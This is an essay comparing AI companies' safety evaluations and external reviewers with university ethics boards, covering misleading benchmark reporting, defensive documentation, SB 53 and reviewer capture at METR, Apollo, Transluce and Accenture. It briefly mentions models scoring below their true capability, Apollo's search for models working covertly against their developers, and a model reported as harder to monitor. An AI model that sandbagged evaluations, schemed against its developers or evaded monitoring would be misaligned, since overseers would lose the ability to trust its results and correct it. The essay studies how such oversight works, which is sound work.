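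A test score can mislead when it is reported in place of an answer. On a test about fixing problems in virology experiments, OpenAI reported 59% for both o3 and its predecessor o1, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio, the nonprofit that built the test, ran a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

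Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts and found that Gemini beat them on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. In one of these comparisons, the humans took a harder version of the test than the model did. Even so, comparing the model with experts gives readers a quite different idea of the danger than comparing it only with earlier models.

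Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, makes a stronger criticism of reports on the same generation of models. OpenAI reported four biology tests for o3 and said the model was close to the limit of one and equalled or beat human experts on the other three. Yet it concluded that o3 was only "on the cusp" of being able to help novices meaningfully. Stein-Perlman objects that OpenAI never explained how it got from the scores to this conclusion, though he does not show that the conclusion was wrong. Anthropic gave thresholds for many of its tests on Claude Sonnet 4, but mostly did not explain what they meant or which tests its conclusion rested on.

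He also doubts that the scores reflect what the models could do. A company could truthfully record a test as completed even if the score was far below what the model could achieve. On some AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.24 from Claude Sonnet 3.7, while METR had earlier got 0.51 from the older Sonnet 3.6. On one set of cyber tests, outside researchers raised a Meta model's score from 5% to 100% by setting it up better. When Google DeepMind recalculated the score on its one test of AI research ability to allow several attempts, it rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72.

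Stein-Perlman admits that he cherry-picked these examples. He also thinks that Google DeepMind's cyber scores were low enough to suggest safety and that Meta's model was not dangerous. Like Reed and colleagues, he judged public documents. A company may leave out details that would help attackers or competitors, and its staff may have argued at length about questions that the report passes over. The companies also wrote their reports before the STREAM standard existed, so their low scores against it do not show that anyone broke a rule.

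Unlike the ethics boards, which often said nothing about the broad question, the AI companies answered it by declaring that a model was below some level of danger. But they published little of the reasoning that led from the test scores to that conclusion. The tests may have become a formality, or the companies may just be poor at writing up their reasons.

Some newer evidence points the other way. After GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench in 2026, OpenAI ran a fresh test and expert-led assessments before placing the model at the Critical level. At least in this case, people at the company treated the score as evidence about the question and looked for more. This is one very prominent case, and the models that Reed and Stein-Perlman examined are long out of date. Reed and colleagues already had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

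### A security target at Anthropic

Drift can also affect what a company builds. Before its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a security standard called ASL-3, meant to keep thieves from copying model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The staff member who led the rewrite described the effects in a personal account in February 2026.

He says the standard prompted a concerted effort across the company, much of which went into a few measures. The most prominent was a set of limits on how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, which make model weights slow to steal because the files are so large. He considers these limits a reasonable bet. But the company's broad concern with security had narrowed to the theft of weights, and then to a few ways of preventing it, and he worries that it neglected duller improvements that would have protected it against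 many kinds of attack.

Staff also disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required protection even against skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time they had. Others thought it did not, and he believes Anthropic probably met this less demanding standard even without the limits on outgoing data. So people could work hard on the same measure without agreeing on its purpose.

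This is not quite what happens when a board fusses over a consent form. The limits were hard to build, and Anthropic's staff chose them because they seemed important. What the two cases share is that a specific item drew effort away from the wider purpose. He adds that when the people who must carry out a requirement find it unreasonable, they may work to satisfy its letter and lose sight of its spirit. (He also describes pressure on the judgement of whether a model had crossed a threshold, which is part of the dispute over the rewrite.)

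His account is useful because outsiders could not have seen any of this in the published policy. But it is one person's view, and he had argued for about a year that the policy he criticises should be replaced. He also credits the same standard with expanding the company's capacity for security work. With a vaguer aim, people might have spread their attention more widely and got less done.

### Where fixed items help

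Lists help prevent omissions. Surgical teams use them to catch familiar steps that someone might forget, and ethics boards can forget things too. Lidz proposed that the chair keep a list of the Common Rule criteria and make sure the board settles each one before moving on. That would have caught the 52 reviews in which nobody compared risks with benefits. He would also let staff check routine matters, such as privacy protections, against a carefully designed list under the chair's oversight, which would give members more time for safety and risk.

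A checklist can put a subject on the agenda, but it can't make anyone think about it. Lidz's *Do IRB meetings follow the Common Rule?* notes that some boards had checklists on vulnerable groups and still never discussed why a study excluded those groups. A member could tick "no vulnerable subjects" without asking whether children might also need the drug being tested. An item such as "Why does this study leave out children, and is that reason good enough?" would be harder to tick off without thinking.

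Fixed items also let outsiders compare companies. All three AI companies reported some version of the virology test, but Google DeepMind gave a margin of error for its score and no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores and no margin of error. Each company could fill its gap by copying the others. Without a common list, a reader might not notice that anything was missing.

Several STREAM criteria concern the reasoning itself. Companies should state what results would have changed their conclusion, how long staff had to interpret the results before deployment, and whether staff disagreed about what the results meant. A company that had skipped the reasoning would struggle to meet these criteria honestly, although it could still respond with stock phrases.

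The standard could itself cause some drift if companies treated a high score on it as the goal. Its first version covers only benchmarks on chemical and biological risk, leaving out attempts by experts to misuse a model and studies of whether a model helps people carry out a dangerous task. Those studies are slower, but they come closer to showing whether somebody could use the model to make a weapon. A company that wanted to look good could polish its benchmark reports and put less work into the studies.

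## Defensive documentation: writing for the inspector

Suppose a federal inspector visits the hospital two years after its board approved the blood-pressure trial. She would struggle to tell whether the board was right to accept two weeks without treatment, since reasonable people could disagree and the regulations give no answer. But she could see in a minute whether the minutes mention every criterion in the Common Rule. If one is missing, the hospital has a problem. After such a visit, the staff will probably add a sentence to all future minutes stating that the board found the risks reasonable in relation to the benefits, whether or not members discussed the risks.

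That sentence is defensive documentation, a record that people write mainly to protect themselves or their institution from blame, not to inform a decision. Inspectors can punish a missing record, but they rarely punish a poor judgement, which is much harder to prove. A defensive record may be true. The board may have weighed the risks carefully, but nobody can tell from a sentence that appears in every file. Writing such records also takes time that staff could have spent on the trial.

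### How ethics boards came to write for auditors

Babb traces this habit to a federal crackdown at the end of the 1990s. Her history draws on interviews with more than fifty people, most of them current or former IRB administrators. She calls the period before the crackdown the era of "approximate compliance". A typical board then had an unpaid faculty chair and one clerical assistant. Members took their ethical duties seriously but often paid little attention to the letter of the regulations, and the federal offices that oversaw the boards had limited authority and few resources.

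In June 1998, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services reported that a high volume of studies and pervasive conflicts of interest were straining institutional review boards. Gary Ellis, who ran the federal office that oversaw the boards, responded with a series of suspensions. In March 1999 his office stopped more than 1,000 studies at Veterans Affairs hospitals over violations of informed consent, and in May it halted all human research at Duke University Medical Center for four days. By 2000, eight institutions had faced similar action. The Office for Human Research Protections replaced Ellis's office in June of that year. In July 2001 it suspended all federally funded research on human subjects at Johns Hopkins University after Ellen Roche, a participant in an asthma study there, died.

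These dates come from *Astralcodexten IRB history error*, an online correction of a popular account by the blogger Scott Alexander. The suspensions began about two years before Roche died and followed a report about overloaded boards and conflicts of interest. Alexander had dated the asthma death to 1998 and said it set off the whole crackdown.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, writes that federal inspections in these years focused largely on small procedural lapses, such as a failure to document every step of a review. Regulators also examined consent, which was the issue in the Veterans Affairs suspension. But a university that wanted to avoid Duke's fate could see that its records mattered a great deal.

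Universities also had more to lose than before. *Regulating Creativity* (Bledsoe, Sherin and colleagues, 2007) notes that the budget of the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, roughly doubled between 1998 and 2003, from $13.6 billion to $27.1 billion. Many universities came to rely on this money for general running costs just as the government showed it was willing to cut off the funding.

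According to Babb, the fear led to paperwork because regulators punished universities for noncompliance without fully defining compliance, and had no power to set precedents on ethical questions. Auditors therefore mainly checked whether a properly constituted committee had considered the required criteria and followed its own policies, and a university had to be able to prove this for every decision. Lawsuits played little part, because the 1974 Act does not let private individuals sue under it and cases about IRBs are rare.

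Universities responded by adopting the most conservative reading of the rules and hiring professionals to apply it, which Babb calls "hypercompliance". By 2007, more than half of respondents to a survey of the field worked in offices with at least three full-time staff. These employees took over exemptions and the first round of revisions, and some became voting members. When the new system delayed medical research too much, the offices standardised their routines to save time, which moved still more decisions from faculty to staff. One unintended result Babb lists is goal displacement, where people serve the procedure and lose sight of its purpose.

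The crackdown may not be the whole explanation. Edward Dove, who reviewed Babb's book for the online law journal Jotwell in 2020, found her thesis convincing on the whole, but noted from his own experience that full-time staff also largely run ethics boards in Canada. American suspensions can't easily account for that, so the growing volume and complexity of research may have created some of these offices anyway. Dove had also studied the ethics committees of Britain's National Health Service, where members still clearly play the central role even though the committees depend on professional staff, so hiring professionals doesn't have to push deliberation aside.

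### What the offices cost and what they offer

Bledsoe and her nine co-authors watched the change at Northwestern University, several of them as members, chairs or staff of ethics boards. In their view, a board's overriding goal had become to protect the university from a federal finding of noncompliance. They describe how social scientists and board representatives, who were formally at odds, worked out a shared language that let the board record compliance and the research go ahead. Researchers ended up helping to create "legal rituals of controlling risks that hardly exist".

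Their evidence comes mostly from one university and from the social sciences, where the risks are usually lower than in medicine. They acknowledge that board members sometimes spot dangers that investigators have missed. As evidence that fear of losing money drove the expansion, they note that nobody had reported growing harm from social research. That is suggestive, but universities might have tightened their reviews of interviews and surveys as part of tightening everything.

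IFP's field research gives an idea of how much paperwork can delay a study. In its worst case, a rare-disease study that used only samples a biobank already held took two and a half years to get approved. The university discouraged the investigators from writing their own application and made them work through an "IRB writer" on its payroll. The first draft took six months. Rounds of contradictory edits and changing requirements followed, all of which went back through the same writer. IFP later described the study, without names, to an independent board that reviews research for a fee. The board thought the study would almost certainly have been exempt, and quoted about seven days and $1,105.

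IFP found other delays of more than a year that it attributes to bureaucracy rather than any real ethical concern. However, it argues for letting researchers choose their own board, so it had a reason to look for bad cases. The independent board had a commercial reason to give an attractive quote. Most of the researchers who criticised their boards would do so only anonymously, for fear of retaliation, which makes their stories hard to check. Defensiveness also may not have caused the two and a half years, since one overworked writer could have been enough. IFP also cites an estimate that delays to ISIS-2, a trial of heart attack treatments published in 1988, caused several thousand deaths, but those delays came a decade before the crackdown.

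There is a good case for the professional offices, and Babb makes part of it from experience. When she joined Boston College's board in 2009, she was given a list of eight standard elements of informed consent and several kinds of waiver, each with its own conditions. She remembers feeling anxious and hoping that somebody else understood the rules, and the staff did. Faculty volunteers rarely have time to master such rules, which can also differ between federal agencies, while full-time employees get better at them through daily practice. Leaving the waivers to staff also frees the board's time, much as Lidz proposed for routine checks.

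Professional staff should also make decisions more consistent, because they apply the same rules to every file, but the evidence for this is weaker. IFP cites a review of 52 studies that found boards differed widely in their speed and judgements, even on identical protocols. Records also have uses beyond defence. Without an application and minutes, nobody can check later what a board knew when it approved a study that went wrong.

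### Two sets of documents at AI companies

AI companies had no federal auditors when they began writing safety frameworks, but California's SB 53 now exposes them to legal penalties. A summary by the law firm Steptoe, *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, gives three examples of violations that could bring a penalty, and each is a missing document: a framework, a disclosure or an incident report. It is much less clear that a company would be penalized if it followed its framework but badly misjudged a model. A California Assembly committee's analysis called the bill "very light-touch" and described transparency as its means of ensuring safety.

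Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, less than two weeks before the law took effect. It was the first major AI company to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic also kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary account of best practice, even where best practice "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law. OpenAI (2026) followed with its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28.

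OpenAI states in the governance framework that it designed the document to meet "baseline legal requirements". Safety staff can propose updates, but the legal department oversees the process and decides which updates are needed. The framework has three tiers for cyberattacks, and the highest is defined in nearly the same way as the Critical level in the Preparedness Framework, but the governance framework does not repeat the promise to halt development at that level.

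In other respects the legal document requires more. It covers harmful manipulation, such as the use of a model for influence operations, and a broader range of ways that people could lose control of a model. OpenAI also commits to recording why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable, and foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This would partly fill the gap that Reed and colleagues found in the 2025 reports. A company that took this duty seriously would produce a record that its own decision-makers could use.

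Keeping separate legal and voluntary documents may help or harm. The legal document could become a minimal text that lawyers maintain for regulators, while the more demanding promises stay in the voluntary policy, where the company can drop them without penalty. But engineers may write more freely in a voluntary policy if they don't have to worry about the legal effect of every sentence. Ethics boards never had this option, since the same minutes had to serve both members and auditors.

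Babb finds that organisations invest in visible gestures of good faith when courts judge compliance, as in employment discrimination, but produce large quantities of procedural records when inspectors judge it. California looks more like the court arrangement, because the attorney general has to seek penalties. If so, the more likely failure there is an impressive framework with little behind it, rather than the excessive paperwork that universities built up. Routine inspections by regulators could change that.

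### What liability does to candour

Anthropic also wants federal law to explicitly prohibit companies from lying about whether they comply with their own frameworks. This rule would give employees a reason to check what they publish. An engineer who thought a draft exaggerated a safeguard's strength could tell colleagues that the sentence was illegal as well as wrong.

The same rule could make reports vaguer. A company might publish "Our filter blocked 97% of attempts in testing" or "We apply appropriate safeguards". An investigator with access to the test results could prove the first sentence false, but it is hard to imagine evidence that would disprove the second, so a cautious lawyer will prefer the second. OpenAI's governance framework uses similar language, committing the company to apply "appropriate safety mitigations" and bring risks down to "acceptable levels". Legal exposure can't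 be the only reason for such wording, because OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, which also relies on broad terms, months before California's law took effect.

Recording honest doubts can also hurt a company in court. Suppose a safety team writes that its filter might not stop a determined expert, and an expert later gets through. The admission was true, so a rule against false statements would not punish the team for it, but anyone suing the company over the harm could use it as evidence. A company that expects lawsuits may therefore prefer its staff to raise such doubts in conversation, where decision-makers might still hear them but later reviewers would not.

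A duty to answer specific questions would limit both problems, since a company could not satisfy it with silence or generalities. It is hard to say how strong these effects are in practice. The GPT-6 Astra system card is mildly encouraging. Eight months after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI still admitted in the card that its new model was harder to monitor.

OpenAI later added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not prove reliability, which is harder to classify. The warning is true, and customers ought to know it when deciding how far to trust the model. It would also give OpenAI a convenient defense if the model later failed. The wording alone does not show which purpose mattered more.

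### A departure from OpenAI

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 after more than three years at the company. He had helped draft its framework for handling risk and supervised the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to a Xinhua report in the Beijing newspaper 新京报, *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足* (2026). He gave his reasons in an essay for *The Atlantic*, and Simon (2026) interviewed him for NPR in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*.

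Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes Robinson's essay. Robinson called his former colleagues smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices, but wrote that as OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" it fails to take the care he believes is necessary. He wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup and slow planning so that one person's mistake cannot lead to disaster.

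OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Constantin mentions that OpenAI shelved a launch that same week because the model had failed the company's own safety tests.

According to press coverage, Robinson complained about speed and care. He was not reported as calling the safety reports false or defensive, so his departure is not direct evidence of defensive documentation. It suggests that a company can publish a detailed report for every launch even though the person in charge of those reports thinks it launches too fast. This is one insider's view, and OpenAI disagrees that it launches too fast.

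### A report that staff had to live with

Anthropic had a more hopeful experience with one document, its ASL-3 safeguards report. In May 2025 the company activated its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed little risk of helping novices make chemical or biological weapons. The protections included classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, and security measures against theft. Anthropic wrote the report to explain to its board and the public why it believed it had met its own standard.

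The staff member who later led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy worked on this report and described its effects in his February 2026 account. The team had to bring together information from many parts of the company to write it, and he says this left them much better able to see where the biggest weaknesses remained and which parts of the argument the rest depended on. Filling in a form about only whether the classifiers were running would not have required that work.

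The report kept influencing decisions after it was finished. Staff regularly have to decide whether to change how the classifiers work or exempt a customer from them, which customers have reason to request because the classifiers sometimes block harmless requests. He says people in these discussions often pointed out that they would have to explain any change in the next update of the report. He liked this pressure because it generally discouraged changes that would raise the risk but still let the company make one when it had a good reason.

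This recollection comes from someone who helped write the report and favours more documents like it. He does not describe any exemption that the company refused because of it, so people may have raised the point and then done what they had planned anyway. He is also unsure whether protecting against these particular misuses was worth the effort. Still, he describes people using a safety document while a decision was open, which does not happen with defensive records.

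One test of whether a document is defensive is whether only an inspector would notice if it disappeared. By that test, Anthropic's report was not defensive, because staff would have missed it the next time a customer asked for an exemption. They could use it to judge such a request because it gave specific reasons for thinking the safeguards were good enough, and weakening a safeguard could make one of those reasons untrue. Almost any change would have been consistent with a report that promised only "appropriate safeguards".

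The staff at Anthropic may not have had purer motives than the staff of a university ethics office, since wanting to avoid explaining an awkward decision in public is also a form of self-protection. But the Anthropic staff worried about having to explain a weaker safeguard rather than a missing form, which is what worries the university staff.

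## Reviewer capture: who pays, appoints and admits the reviewer

Reviewer capture happens when a reviewer comes to serve the interests of the party under review, through money, employment, access or a shared outlook. For example, a cardiologist who reviews a trial for a hospital's board may know exactly why two weeks without a blood-pressure drug is dangerous, and may write an honest note about it. But if the trial's sponsor also pays him to give talks, he may find the danger a little easier to accept. Capture doesn't require a bribe, and the cardiologist may sincerely believe he weighed the risk fairly.

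Capture can turn a review into ritual even when the reviewers have full power to stop a project. A board that can refuse a trial will never do so if its members would find reasons to accept any plausible danger.

### Four routes to capture

Payment is the most obvious route to capture, because a reviewer who depends on fees from the people it reviews has a reason to keep them as customers. If payment were distorting reviews, strict reviewers would lose clients to lenient ones, and a reviewer would go easier on its clients' projects than on those someone else paid it to review. Both patterns could have other causes, though. Clients may leave a strict reviewer because it is slow, and those who pay for a review may bring better-prepared projects.

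A reviewer employed by the organisation depends on it for salary, promotion and friendships, and an outside reviewer may hope to work there one day. If these ties influence reviews, we would expect findings to get milder as a project matters more to the reviewer's superiors, and people who raise serious objections to leave or stop being promoted. But insiders may also be milder because they know reassuring details that outsiders don't, and a company may hire an outside reviewer simply because she is good at the work.

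A reviewer who takes no money from a company may still need its permission to see its models, documents and staff. If this dependence affects reviews, reviewers would soften their criticism before their access is due for renewal and avoid some subjects, and companies would stop inviting their harshest critics. But companies sometimes have sound security reasons for refusing access, and greater access may give a reviewer good reason to be less worried.

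Reviewers can share a company's outlook even if the company doesn't pay them or control their access. People who trained together and read the same papers tend to worry about the same dangers and overlook the same ones. The sign of this would be that the reviewers and the company agree, while competent people from other fields who look at the same evidence do not. Agreement between the reviewers and the company proves little by itself, because both may be right.

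### Board members with ties to industry

*Financial Relationships between Institutional Review Board Members and Industry* (Campbell, Weissman and colleagues, 2006) surveyed board members at 100 academic institutions and received 574 replies, a response rate of about two-thirds. Of the respondents, 36% had at least one tie to industry in the previous year, such as consulting work or research funding.

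Many of those ties had no bearing on the studies the members reviewed. The more worrying group is the 78 members (15%) whose board had considered a study from a company they had ties to or from one of its competitors. Of these, 58% always told a board official about the tie and 23% never did. About a fifth said they always voted on such studies, despite the federal ban.

The survey could not measure whether board members who voted with a conflict voted differently because of it. About 86% of respondents had never thought that a colleague's ties improperly affected a decision, and most valued colleagues' experience of industry when reviewing company studies. These answers are less reassuring if board members share the outlook that produces bias, since they may then fail to notice it in one another.

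When Campbell and colleagues repeated the survey in 2014, about a third of members still had ties to industry. Those with a conflict had become more likely to disclose it and less likely to vote. Such ties may therefore be hard to remove, but how members act when they have a conflict can change.

The surveys leave out the tie that nearly all university members share, their employer. Apart from the one required outsider, they may all be paid by a university that depends on research grants, and may expect the same colleagues to review their own studies next year.

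### Commercial boards and the 2009 test

A commercial board has a more direct interest in approval, because the company or researcher seeking approval chooses and pays it. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) that commercial boards' share of reviews of investigational drug research rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021. Sponsors of trials at many hospitals find it convenient to deal with one board, and since 2020 federal rules have required a single board for most federally funded studies at several institutions.

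Emanuel, Lemmens and Elliott (2006) debated for-profit review in *Should Society Allow Research Ethics Boards to Be Run As For-Profit Enterprises?* Lemmens and Elliott argued against it because a board that competes for clients has a reason to please them. Emanuel replied that university boards also have a conflict of interest because their institutions gain money and prestige from the research. He added that nobody had shown commercial boards to be worse. A commercial board can also pay its members the same whichever way they vote.

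If payment were corrupting reviews, researchers refused by one board might look for a more lenient one. In 2002 the Food and Drug Administration considered making researchers disclose earlier reviews, but it dropped the idea in 2006 after finding little evidence of a serious problem. However, board shopping would be easy to miss when nobody has to report it.

The GAO tested review boards more directly in *Human Subjects Research* (2009). Its investigators invented a medical device company, a researcher and a gel that surgeons would pour into a patient's abdomen after an operation. They then sent three commercial boards a plan for testing the gel on people.

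Two boards rejected the study as too risky for patients, and people there harshly criticized it to the investigators. The third, Coast IRB in Colorado, approved it without discovering that the company and researcher did not exist. At a congressional hearing on the test, lawmakers said Coast had approved several hundred studies over five years without rejecting any. Coast stopped taking new studies the following month and soon closed.

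Coast's record could reflect capture by payment, but it could also reflect carelessness. The GAO tested only three boards, none of them at a university, so its results don't show whether commercial boards are easier to fool. The two that refused gave up a fee. In another part of the investigation, the federal health department registered an ethics board that the GAO had made up, even though the officials there had no fee at stake. This suggests that the whole system relied too much on applicants telling the truth.

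Fourteen years later, the GAO found that regulators still knew little about how well any of the boards worked. The Office for Human Research Protections carried out only three or four routine inspections a year, while the FDA averaged 133. Neither agency had assessed whether it inspected enough boards, or measured how effectively boards protect people. The GAO recommended that they do both.

Defenders of commercial boards usually say they are faster and no less careful. There is some evidence that they are faster, including the seven-day quote IFP obtained for the delayed rare-disease study. They may also be no less careful, but finding out would take something like the GAO's test, repeated across many commercial and university boards.

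### Who tests the models, and with whose money

AI companies mostly test their own models. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) examines 75 public system cards, the reports companies publish with new models, and traces each evaluation they cite to the organisation that ran it and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. There were few outside evaluators. The same ones appeared in several companies' cards, and some received funding from the developers they helped evaluate.

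The 68% measures how much readers must rely on the company's employees, but it does not measure bias. The count gives a quick automated benchmark the same weight as a long study by outside experts, and companies have good reason to run the quick tests themselves. Employees who find something troubling need a safe way to report it. In February 2026, Anthropic expanded its channels for reporting violations of its safety framework and added a way for staff to make informal inquiries. The policy also forbids retaliation.

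The same research found that money for outside evaluation comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is more concentrated than chance would produce. We would expect some concentration because few funders are interested in such specialised work. But it would be worrying if these funders favoured evaluators who shared their views, because the whole field might then miss the same dangers. The mapping covers only disclosed funding.

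METR, the outside evaluator with the deepest access to AI companies, has tried to prevent them from influencing it through payment. It says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers. Its money comes from foundations, individual donors and a few public bodies, including a small contract with the European AI Office. However, it accepts large amounts of free use of the companies' models.

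METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in an undated fundraising post that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". At the time, METR was open to donations from some lab employees, but its stated rule is now stricter. Barnes also described how hard it was to recruit people when AI companies offered such high pay. An evaluator who may later want a job at one of those companies has a reason to avoid antagonizing them, and METR's donation rules don't address that.

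Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that METR works from a research center that also hosts lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties to a client would have to step aside. METR also has only about 35 employees, compared with thousands at Anthropic, and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

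Gyges also traces a ten-million-dollar grant that METR received through a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, back to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suggests that the donors may have intended the money for METR from the start, but admits that this can't be proved. The field has so few funders that an evaluator could end up with such a connection without anyone planning it.

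The social ties are harder to dismiss, since METR reports them itself. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR publicly questioned whether Anthropic's models had stayed below an early warning threshold. One disagreement can't rule out a shared outlook on other matters, but we would expect a reviewer worried about losing access to avoid disagreeing in public.

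In September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's staff will work inside Anthropic, trying to misuse its newest models and testing its safeguards. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluation, and Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code.

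Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government money would be better, but said that neither source exists yet. A randomised trial in Gujarat, India, tested pooled payment with pollution auditors. Accenture has many other clients, so it may find it easier to lose Anthropic's business than a small firm would, but it may also want to protect a valuable commercial partnership. Comparing its findings with those of unpaid evaluators on the same models would begin to show which of these matters more.

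### The terms of embedded assessment

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic can't publish everything that bears on its safety decisions, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the information and report their conclusions. It thinks evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

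Six METR employees now work with Anthropic's internal tools, using offices and equipment the company supplies, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto publication, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged on September 12 to give outside evaluators similar access. On November 16 the company announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will look for signs that models work covertly against their developers, Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests, and METR will study the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training.

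The table compares these terms with the power of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust over outside reviews of risk reports. Anthropic's public log describes that power in one sentence, which does not cover payment, redaction or publication.

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's individual staff | Anthropic, subject to the Trust's approval; the Trust can also request a review |
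| Who pays | METR's own funders; Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace | Transluce takes no payment, and METR takes no money from AI companies; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs | Not specified in the log |
| Who admits | Anthropic, with employee-like access | OpenAI, within a scope agreed with each assessor | Not specified in the log |
| Who may redact | Anthropic, though METR may disclose that it did | OpenAI may request redactions; Apollo and Transluce may explain how these affect their conclusions | Not specified in the log |
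| Who may publish | METR, with no Anthropic veto | The assessors, with limits on some kinds of evidence | Not specified in the log |

OpenAI sets different limits on evidence for different assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes a six-week study with access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about such models, even though a company could use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it to customers. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report.

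Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Readers could then see whether OpenAI kept evaluators away from a particular subject, which would help them spot any use of access to pressure Transluce. But Transluce also hopes to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027, and the two sides have not settled the terms, which gives it a reason to maintain a good relationship with OpenAI.

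Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that nobody monitored a training run for a week. If the logs are incomplete and OpenAI declines to confirm the remark, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

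The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest misunderstandings, which could do damage in a published report. It may also remove evidence that outsiders could not get any other way. The effect will depend on how often OpenAI declines.

Goodfire's work is harder to call independent review because it is mainly meant for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work and mentions a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had rejected the idea. A reviewer that might sell itself to the company it reviews has an unusually strong reason to please that company, although Goodfire's refusal suggests that it values its independence.

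Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and considers its partners credible, but argues that it does not fulfil Altman's pledge. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Many AI safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of what OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI has at least loosened its control over publication since June, when its communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026).

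When a lab gives a reviewer deeper access, readers may be able to check less of the evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed METR much more, but then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

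Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers, which is plausible. METR said it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's reading of it, so METR's independence matters more than it did when the evidence was public.

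The Trust could strengthen reviewers' independence by rejecting those who are too close to Anthropic. Trust members are paid only for their time, according to Anthropic's announcement that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, had joined. Existing members choose new ones in consultation with the company. Bernanke will also contribute to Anthropic's economic research, which may help him understand the business but also makes him a colleague of people whose decisions he oversees. Anthropic makes the initial selection of reviewers, so the Trust may have no power to name a tougher reviewer after rejecting a friendly one.

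### Examiners who live with the bank

Anthropic likens METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already made the comparison in September, when he proposed that every frontier company admit such evaluators. Bank examiners are a useful test of the idea because they lack some of the weaknesses that critics see in METR. They work for a public authority, and a bank can't remove them for being difficult.

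After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia and former banker, to examine what had gone wrong with its supervision. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) drew on interviews with about two dozen people, many of them New York Fed staff. Beim found that supervisors had deferred too much to the banks, which made them less aggressive in looking for problems and following up on them. One employee told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in."

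The examiners had public salaries and a legal right to information, so neither fees nor the threat of expulsion can easily explain this. A shared outlook with the bankers is a likelier cause, perhaps along with the hope of a job at a bank. Even with legal access, the examiners also needed bankers to explain complicated businesses, and people explain things more willingly to someone they like.

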